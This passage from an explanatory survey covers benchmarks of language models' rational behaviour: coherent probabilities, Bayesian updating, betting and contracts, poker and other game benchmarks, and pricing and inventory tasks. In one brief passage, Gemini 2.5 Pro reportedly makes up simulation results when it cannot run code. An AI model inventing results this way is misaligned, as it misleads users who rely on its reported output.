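Questions that linked two stocks, or two days, produced more contradictions than separate questions about each. Adding questions can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, because the bettor has more tickets to trade. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets with the same number of questions, and answers to the more closely linked sets were still less coherent.

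Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated the problem, because the query made it clear that the answers had to add up. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little. 95% of the answers were identical across all five attempts, so randomness was not the main cause of the contradictions.

### Whether separate sessions are one agent

One could object that the test is unfair because a model cannot see in one session what it said in others, and we don't call two human forecasters irrational for disagreeing with each other. Andrews accepts part of this objection when he advises keeping the role fixed.

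Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared the two settings directly. They asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios, each of which tested one of three rules:

- An event and its opposite must have probabilities that add up to 1.
- A broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

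In separate chats, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a higher chance of holding at least 75% of the Donbas than of holding at least 70%. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, failed once in 30.

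These rates don't measure the size of the contradictions, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure. Some of their paired descriptions also differ slightly in meaning. For example, a court can temporarily "block" a rule without having "struck it down". Still, failures were less common within a single chat, which suggests that the models can apply the rules of probability but break them when they can't see their earlier answers.

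The reply is strongest for models that reason at length, because their reasoning can lead two sessions to different views of the same evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had a model write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case and asked it for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from which passage the model had written. Probabilities given after one passage still helped to predict decisions made after another, so sessions of the same model share many of their beliefs.

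In the stock experiment, though, every session had the same instructions and the same 60 returns, and the model usually gave the same answer when asked again. The sessions differed only in which event they asked about, which should not change a forecaster's view of the stock. The contradictions also affect a user who asks related questions on different days, whether or not the sessions count as a single agent.

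### Updating on evidence

A rational agent must also use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities when it gets new evidence. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented proteins, so that a model could not rely on anything it had read. In one problem, an unknown sample was equally likely to be any of four proteins, and the model knew the average and the spread of a certain measurement for each. The reading was −1.4657. The table shows how likely each protein was to produce a reading near this value, and the probabilities that Gemma-4-31B gave:

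| Protein | Likelihood of the reading | Correct probability | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Each of the other two | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Since the four proteins were equally likely at the start, the probability of Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967. Without reasoning, the model picked the right protein but gave it far too low a probability.

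In the full experiment, the models chose which measurements to take and updated their probabilities after each one. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. Its remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors, and it often wrote thousands of extra words rechecking a correct answer.

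A harder version had no exact formula, so the answer required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the method, but when it had no way to run code, it made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266.

This is good evidence that reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule when the problem supplies all the necessary numbers. Our shopkeeper would still have to estimate how likely a slow Monday is in a week that turns out busy, and the protein problems don't test that.

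Incoherence over time can also cost an agent money. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance now, but expects to change this to 80% or 20%, with equal probability, after hearing some news. Its expected future probability is 50%, which is 10 percentage points below its present one. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the gap is D, a bettor can take up to D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth under the paper's betting rules, or about 9% here. The paper studied statistical prediction models in general, and found that the harm incoherence did to real decisions depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

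### Paid contracts and stated confidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether a model's probabilities guide its choices by offering models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

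Every model faced 512 sequences of nine contracts. Half of the contracts came from tasks that all the models could solve and half from tasks that none could. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents a contract. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in view, so a model could learn from its failures.

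All the models were overconfident and remained so after nine contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still became much more selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mostly by declining more often, since their ability to tell solvable tasks from impossible ones barely changed.

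Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the decisions fitted the stated chances. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold of confidence above which a model accepted and below which it declined, and such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold p, a model with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which reveals its utility function u:

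p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

For example, suppose a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 60%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.6 + 0.4 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −1.5. Losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much to this model as gaining one. A risk-neutral model would have a threshold of 50%. All the models were risk averse.

The high thresholds could also arise because the models correct for their overconfidence. A model might give itself a 70% chance of success on tasks that it solves only half the time. If past failures have taught it to discount its estimates, it may decline those contracts to maximise profit. The calculation takes the 70% at face value, so this sensible correction would look like risk aversion. The instructions also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and warned them that past failures were a sign of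 overconfidence.

The models also gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, so a model could have made its decision match the number it had just written. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking for medical probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. The decisions helped predict a patient's diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probabilities, so the probabilities left out some of the information the models had. The difference was small for the strongest models.

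Smolin and Wilder found a similar pattern when they asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models behaved differently depending on how a decision was framed. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth taking when the chance of winning is above one third. The same threshold applies to acting on a possible event when missing it is twice as bad as a false alarm. The weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet than to act. Risk aversion could justify this difference, but the strongest models showed hardly any.

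The size of a model's bet can also show how confident it is, which a plain yes or no doesn't. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, a small 2025 pilot with a fictional currency, models were right about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, but much less reliable when they bet very little.

Small models have more trouble acting on their own probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave them simple choices between acting and not acting. In one, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and those probabilities shifted when payoffs were added, although the facts of the case stayed the same.

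Training on worked decisions made the small models much more coherent, including on subjects that the training left out. The training examples used each model's own original probability and the action that followed from it, whether or not the student had dropped out. So a model that badly underestimated the risk would learn to withhold support more consistently.

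## Games that models actually play

In a game, the uncertain event is another player's choice, and that player may be trying to guess what the model will do, whereas a stock's return tomorrow doesn't depend on what a forecaster expects. The small game below shows why this difference makes a model's play hard to score. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
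|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row D | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Removing dominated strategies one at a time also solves this game. C gives the column player a higher payoff than R in both rows, so R is removed first, followed by D and then L. That leaves U and C, the only Nash equilibrium.

If the row player thinks her opponent will pick R with probability p, she expects to earn 1 − p from U and 2p from D, so she should choose D whenever p is above one third. An opponent who chooses a column at random picks R a third of the time, and then both rows earn 2/3 on average. Against an opponent who picks R more often than that, equilibrium play earns less than D.

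A tester has to decide whether to score equilibrium play or earnings. Board-game rankings often use a win rate, which does not measure the size of each win. STEER's exam questions mostly avoided the choice by stating the opponent's move or the desired behaviour.

### Card games that nobody has played before

The most thorough recent test, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), uses a program to generate new two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. In one, each player has 10 chips and three cards from a deck of eight. Between betting rounds, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. A pair of jacks adds 3 to a hand's score and each king subtracts 3. A model can use its general knowledge of poker in these games, but it can't have memorised their solutions.

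Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 games and ran 40,412 matches between twelve models, which they told to maximise expected chips. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained from a better seat. The researchers then estimated each model's average chip lead per game over the average model. Winning 3 chips from an opponent counts as a lead of 6, because the opponent also loses 3. GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.72, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.64 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.45, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B scored −2.56.

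The order at the top is uncertain because the plausible range for GPT-6 Astra (0.52 to 0.94) includes the scores of the next three models. Ranking by wins instead of chips also changed the order somewhat (rank correlation 0.77).

The researchers could compute an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games, and they had ten models play against it. These games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so the best possible result against an equilibrium player is to break even on average over both seats. The five models the researchers classed as frontier models did so, with an average of −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. In 99.1% of its decisions, GPT-6 Astra picked an action that no alternative could have improved on. The result doesn't cover the hardest games, which were too large to solve.

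Shadarevian and colleagues also tested whether models could exploit a flawed opponent, as the row player does by choosing D. They had three models write complete strategy programs, and other models then played against those programs. In some matches the rulebook described the opponent's strategy, and in others it did not. On five solved games, the team could score each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best:

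| Model | Opponent's strategy disclosed | Opponent's strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are within the margin of error. The two strong models played almost perfectly once they knew what the opponent would do, while Llama failed to use that information. The strong models' lower scores against hidden strategies don't show irrationality, since nobody can fully exploit a strategy they don't know.

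Every match was a single deal and the models kept no memory of earlier ones, so the study can't show whether a model would learn an opponent's habits over a long series. The ranking of the models carried over to six other games, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two rankings.

### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have, is far larger than the generated games. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a specialist program that approximates equilibrium play. The researchers work for the company that makes the program. They used a statistical method that removes much of the luck, and reported results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hundred hands:

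| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Random actions | −284.9 |

In poker, GPT-4 lost money twice as fast as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost it at a quarter of that player's rate. That is still a large loss, since a strong professional typically wins about 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

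Even these figures may overstate how well the models play, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't punish every mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who is equally likely to pick each move, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so Provost and colleagues can measure only mistakes that lose money against near-perfect play. They found others by inspecting the models' choices. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised with only its best starting hands, which would let an observant opponent guess what it held.

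Models' rankings by skill and by winnings can also differ. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven frontier models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands and rated them on nine skills, such as bet sizing. Claude Opus 4.6 won 15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 sessions, but its average skill rating was only the fifth highest, so the ratings would have misled someone choosing a model to earn money at that table.

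### Playing at random on purpose

In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to randomise. Economists call a plan that assigns a probability to each action a mixed strategy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a game in which the right probabilities are counterintuitive. With the smallest base prize and the largest bonus, the payoffs in dollars are:

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
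|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Row: Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities must leave the other player with nothing to gain by switching. If Row plays Top half the time, Column averages 15 from either action. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row is indifferent when

80q + 10(1 − q) = 10q + 20(1 − q)

which gives q = 1/8. When the top-left prize is 20 instead of 80, q is 1/2, and Row's probability of Top is still one half. Raising Row's prize should therefore change Column's behaviour and leave Row's alone.

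Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not the companies' strongest models. With the prize at its highest and reasoning on, all six chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Similarly, 96% of people chose Top in a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt.

Always choosing Top is easy to exploit. A column player who expects it picks Right every time and earns 20 instead of 15, and Row's average falls from 18.75 to 10. But Top is the best response to GPT-6 Luna, which chose Left 23.1% of the time when playing as Column. At that rate, Top earns Row about 26.20 on average and Bottom about 17.70. Foster's results show that the models are predictable, but not that they would lose money to one another.

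Foster then removed the strategic part of the task and told models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 25%, and the other letter otherwise. No model did this reliably without help, and showing a model its own earlier choices didn't solve the problem. Access to a random number generator improved the results sharply, but most models remained exploitable in the game itself because they still chose the wrong probabilities.

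The strongest models seem to have lost little by being predictable in the generated card games. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this. Their calculation assumes that the model plays the equilibrium at all its other decisions, so the true figure could be higher.

### Famous games in disguise

Older test suites relied on well-known games. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ten of them, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a small version of poker. Models of that time failed at games without chance or hidden information but were competitive where chance played a part. Luck narrows the gap between strong and weak players, so the second result is weaker evidence of skill. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) covers all 144 standard types of two-player, two-action game and combines them into longer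 problems. The early reasoning model o1-mini got 66.6% right when the games came in sequence and 60.0% when they ran in parallel.

*GLEE* (2024), by Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, moved to games played through written messages. Two players divide a sum of money, haggle over a product, or act as seller and buyer, with the seller trying to persuade the buyer that a product is good. The team measured what each player gained and how well the pair did together, because a bargainer who holds out for a larger share can leave both sides with nothing.

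Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run an ongoing competition called Game Arena. In chess, *Game Arena* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a rating of 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 a rating of 236, and found that weaker models made more illegal moves as a game went on. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's expansion to ten games, including poker and bargaining. The overall rating weights each game equally and records only wins, draws and losses, so it rewards frequent wins regardless of their size.

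Tests that use famous games risk contamination. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the equilibria of games such as the prisoner's dilemma appear thousands of times in training text, so a model could give the textbook answer without working it out. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish recall from reasoning.

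Disguising a familiar game can show whether a model needs to recognise it to play it well. Suppose two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit into a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. This version is also well known, so *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) also added 5 to every number. Nearly every model then became much worse at recognising the game, but only some, such as GPT-5 nano, played it less well. GPT-5.4 played near-optimally in every version. Strong models evidently don't need to recognise tic-tac-toe to play it well, though the game is small enough for a reasoning model to search completely.

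Researchers can also change a game's payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Both usually get nothing after a rejection, so a second player who cares only about money should accept an offer of 30. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version in which rejecting pays the second player 40 points, so she should turn down 30. A model that accepts it may be repeating the answer to the standard game. The researchers present a fixed list of offers from 10 to 50, because models playing one another might never propose a split that shows whether the second player is recalling the usual answer or responding to the new payoffs.

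Multiplying every prize in Foster's game by ten should make no difference, and it moved no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. The order of the options should not matter either, but it had a much larger effect. When the top-left prize is only 20, both of Row's actions are equally good against a balanced opponent. Gemma 4, playing as Row, chose whichever action was listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had swapped the order in half of the prompts, so the average choice was one half, exactly as in equilibrium, although the model had not randomised.

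Stories can move behaviour even further. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used a bluffing game in which each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4 points and a false accusation costs 2. In the equilibrium they computed, players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. One third of the claims at each of these levels are then bluffs, and a challenge earns

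⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 2 = 0

on average, so neither challenging nor staying quiet has an advantage. When the researchers presented the game differently, GPT-4o mini's bluff rate jumped from 0.08 to about 0.66, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 0.59. A single test of GPT-4o mini would have shown either a very honest player or a habitual bluffer, depending on the wording.

The first release of this study reported the opposite pattern because of a bug in the analysis. It also used the wrong equilibrium as its target. A limit on answer length caused some models to return empty replies, which the software replaced with fixed moves and counted as the models' own choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found and corrected these errors themselves. Others building such tests should publish transcripts, as they did, because readers can't tell from a score alone whether the model made the moves being scored.

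### Stating the best response and playing it

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) reported that GPT-4 worked out an accurate belief about its opponent more than 95% of the time but chose the best action given that belief only about 70% of the time. When the researchers put the belief in the prompt, it chose correctly every time or nearly so, which suggests that it could calculate a best response but often failed to use a belief it had worked out itself.

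Akata, Schulz and colleagues found a similar gap in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their games, two players want to meet but prefer different events, and a fair solution is to take turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who alternated. Its coordination improved, including with human players, when the team asked it to predict the partner's move before making its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as a bridge between social prediction and social action.

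In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured beliefs inside the model. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with fixed probabilities. They trained a simple statistical tool to read an estimate of those probabilities from the model's internal activity. The best response to that estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama covered 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Best responses to the beliefs the models stated in words would also have earned more than their actual play.

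These models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and in the example prompt they had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The results are therefore better evidence of how models answer quickly than of how reasoning models play. In the disclosed-strategy matches, by contrast, the stronger models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded almost perfectly to a strategy they could read.

Poker remains difficult because each decision involves many considerations. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, observe that frontier models can explain standard poker concepts fluently but then apply the wrong one. They wrote a library of expert advice covering about 60 betting situations and a program that shows the model only the relevant advice and narrows its options. Against GTO Wizard AI, this cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands and Claude Opus 4.6's from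 20.4 to 8.0.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and needed it activated. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the library also contains tables of how often to play each starting hand, which a model may not have known precisely. Models also make errors that involve no strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 once described its hand as a worthless king and queen when it held a seven and a four, with two more fours on the table.

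The gap between stating an equilibrium and playing it is clearest in games that require randomising. Foster cites a 2025 study by Silva in which models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it. Each new conversation starts without a record of the last, so a model whose reasoning leads to the same answer every time is predictable, even if it can state that it shouldn't be.

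### Cooperation as an error or a preference

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so cooperating in a single round is a dominated strategy. A tester might therefore mark it as an error without asking what the model expected the other player to do.

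That verdict assumes the player cares only about her own points. The table below adds two players with different preferences. The first values each point the other person receives at half of one of her own. The second dislikes unequal outcomes and subtracts half a point for every point of difference between their scores.

| Her move, the other's move | Own points only | Cares about the other | Dislikes inequality |
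|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

A player who cares about the other should always cooperate, while one who dislikes inequality should cooperate only if she expects the other to do so. Both are economically rational, since neither breaks an axiom. A single choice can't distinguish either player from a model that misread the payoff table, but several choices can. If a tester reveals that the other player has defected, the player who cares about the other still cooperates and the one who dislikes inequality does not. Varying the payoffs would then show whether any one set of preferences explains all the answers.

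*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, and all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the standard single-round game. When the researchers told the models how similar their opponent was to them, most of them switched to full cooperation once the similarity reached a threshold between 60% and 80%.

The model may be treating 70% similarity as a 70% chance that the opponent will make the same choice. If that chance is s, the payoffs above give an average of 3s for cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better when s is above 2/3. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the model's choice doesn't cause the opponent's. Defecting still earns more if the opponent's move is held fixed, as in the standard definition of a best response. But two copies of one model that reason alike will probably make the same choice,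 which earns them 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), researchers told thirteen models only that their counterparts were the same model. Two frontier models consistently earned more than the equilibrium payoff in two-player games, but the gains shrank in teams of four or more.

Repeated rounds give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose two players play ten rounds, each earning 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, always cooperating earns 30, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32, and always defecting earns 14. Yet if both players are rational, know this about each other and know when the game ends, the only equilibrium outcome is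 defection in every round. Both defect in round ten because no later round remains in which to punish them. That removes any reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. A score based on equilibrium would therefore favor always defecting, which earns the least of the three strategies against this opponent.

Current models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round version of the game. Anthropic's models cooperated in roughly 70% of rounds, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Some models cooperated to the end, some defected only in round ten, and some defected from the start. If a model is told to maximise points, cooperating in round ten is a mistake, though it loses only 2 points against the copying opponent. Defecting from the start can be a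 mistake that loses far more points.

Rational play also depends on whether the players know when the game will end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first compared their models' high cooperation over 15 rounds with the equilibrium of always defecting. They later withdrew the comparison because they had never told the models when the game would end. A player who expects enough further rounds can rationally cooperate.

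Human behaviour is another standard for judging how models play. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) notes that cooperation is fairly common among human players, even in single-round games. A model that sometimes cooperates may therefore be closer to human behaviour than one that always defects.

Benchmarks can reward a habit in one test and penalise it in another. In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the team that retrained a model on STEER questions) count defection in a one-off prisoner's dilemma as rational, but under collective rationality they give higher marks for cooperation when the game repeats without end. Economic theory supports treating the two games differently, but a model that always cooperates would fail the first test and pass the second without having reasoned about either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models contributed less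 than traditional models in games where players pay into a shared pot. Its title presents this as a failure, while Zhou and colleagues count keeping one's own tokens as rational when such a game is played once.

Wording can also change what a choice means. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compares a neutral prisoner's dilemma with one whose options are to cooperate fairly or to exploit the other person for personal gain. The points are identical, but the second wording gives a player who cares about fairness a reason not to defect that isn't in the payoff table. Both prompts tell the model to maximise its total points, so a model that follows this instruction should ignore the labels. A difference between the two versions would show that some other preference, or a habit picked up in training, had overridden that goal.

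## Pricing, purchasing and bidding tasks with a known best answer

A model's play is easier to score when the tester replaces its opponent with a fixed rule, such as a demand curve that determines how much customers buy at each price. A program can then calculate the best possible result, and the tester can report what share of that result the model achieved.

### Learning a market by trial

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks of this kind in which the model has to discover the rules of the market by acting.

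- Procurement: the model has a budget and a menu of deals, and has to find the most useful combination. It doesn't know how useful each product is.
- Scheduling: the model assigns workers to tasks without knowing which pairings suit both sides. After each attempt it hears about problems, such as a worker and a task that would both be better off together than in their current pairings.
- Pricing: the model sets prices and sees what sells. Demand changes over time, so a price that was once the best can become a poor one.

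A program generates every instance, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Each task has basic, medium and hard versions, with more products or workers in the harder ones. The model acts over 100 rounds and can call tools to look up past results, submit a decision, and write or read notes. The notes carry what the model has learned from one round to the next.

Suppose a model sets the price for a shop that pays 4 for each unit and sells 100 − 5p units at price p. The model isn't given the demand formula. It starts at a price of 8 and sells 60 units, then tries 10 and sells 50. Assuming demand is linear, these two observations are enough to work out the formula, and the most profitable price is 12. The table compares a model that gets this right with three that don't.

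| What happens | Final price | Profit per round | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out the best price and charges it | 12 | 320 | 100% |
| It never tries a second price | 8 | 240 | 75% |
| It learns the formula but maximises revenue instead of profit | 10 | 300 | 94% |
| It works out the best price, then ignores its notes and returns to 8 | 8 | 240 | 75% |

The second model failed to explore, the third failed to compute and the fourth failed to use what it had learned. The second and fourth models have the same score, so the tester needs the record of each round to tell them apart. Fish and colleagues therefore also measure how much a model explores and how often it repeats a known error.

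A rational agent weighs the cost of exploring against the value of what it learns. In this example, trying a price of 19 would bring in only 75, which is 165 less than staying at 8. But knowing the best price adds 80 to the profit of every later round, so the agent recovers the loss within three of them. With 100 rounds left, never trying a second price is a clear mistake, but trying 19 in the last two rounds would also be a mistake. A score that averages all the rounds includes the profit lost to exploring, unlike one that counts only the final decision.

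### Whose demand curve?

The best price in these tasks depends on the demand formula the designer chose. The shop's two observations (60 units at 8 and 50 at 10) also fit a curve on which each 1% rise in price lowers sales by about 0.82%. At a price of 20, the straight line predicts no sales and the curve predicts about 28 units. On the curve, profit keeps rising with the price, so there is no best price. A careful model would try a higher price to find out which formula is right, but a model that simply assumed the designer's formula could score better with less evidence.

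The formula in each task also leaves out things that can matter in a real business, such as customers who resent a price rise, a supplier who delivers late, or a rival who copies the new price. A high score is good evidence that a model can experiment and learn from numbers, but weaker evidence that it could run a shop, where part of the job is noticing which facts matter.

### Litmus tests

Some economic choices have no best answer even when the designer knows everything about the market. Fish and colleagues test these separately with what they call litmus tests, which measure a model's tendencies when two reasonable goals conflict.

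One litmus test measures how a model trades off efficiency and equality when it assigns work. Suppose Ana produces 30 in revenue per task, Ben produces 20, and each earns 10 per task. Giving all ten tasks to Ana brings in 300, but she earns 100 and Ben earns nothing. Splitting the tasks equally brings in 250 and pays each of them 50. A model that splits the work gives up 50 in revenue for equal pay, which is consistent with expected utility theory. Other litmus tests measure whether a model prefers money now or more money later, and whether it competes on price or keeps prices high alongside other sellers.

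A litmus score means little if the model can't carry out either goal. A model might give Ben half the work because it values equality, or because it didn't notice that Ana was more productive. The tester can check by telling the model to maximise revenue alone and seeing whether Ana gets all ten tasks.

### Ordering stock before demand is known

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless the next day. Let Cᵤ be the profit lost on each paper the seller could have sold but didn't stock, and Cₒ the money lost on each unsold paper. The seller should keep adding papers until the chance that demand falls short of the order reaches Cᵤ/(Cᵤ + Cₒ), which is known as the critical ratio. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026)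 gives the standard formula:

best order = F⁻¹(Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ))

Here F⁻¹(q) is the level that demand will not exceed with probability q. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 and a newspaper sells for 12. If the seller pays 3 for each copy, the critical ratio is 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75 and the best order is 225. If the seller pays 9, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested models on a high-margin and a low-margin problem with these same best orders. The table shows the average orders reported in the paper and the average profit each order would earn at the prices in the example.

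| Who orders | High-margin order | Profit | Low-margin order | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 225 | 1,013 | 75 | 113 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |

When margins were high, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered too little but would still have earned about 95% of the best possible profit. When margins were low, all three models ordered so much that they would have lost money on average. People made the same kind of mistake but cut their order by 43 papers when the margin fell. GPT-4 cut its order by only 7, and Llama raised its order.

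Caution can't explain the low-margin orders, because buying more papers is riskier. The models seem to have ordered slightly more than the average demand of about 150, whatever the margin. These are old models, though, and a reasoning model that has learned the formula should be able to do the calculation easily.

*AIM-Bench* (2025) extends the problem to 20 rounds, which can show whether a model adjusts its orders towards recent demand. If each day's demand is independent and the seller knows the odds, high demand on Monday is no reason to order more for Tuesday. The benchmark also states the goal in two equivalent ways, as maximising expected profit or as minimising the shortfall from what a seller with perfect information would earn. A consistent model should order the same amount in both versions.

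Instead of placing each order itself, a language model can write an ordering rule for a program to follow, as one did in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026). The program forecasts how much usable stock will remain when the next delivery arrives, adds an allowance for uncertainty to that forecast, and orders enough to reach a target, up to a physical limit. With a target of 100, a forecast of 70 and an allowance of 5, it orders 25. Inventory researchers already knew the version without the allowance. A company can test such a rule on thousands of simulated days before using it, and the program will apply the same formula throughout the month.

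### Bidding one's true value

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, and *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) proves this case by case.

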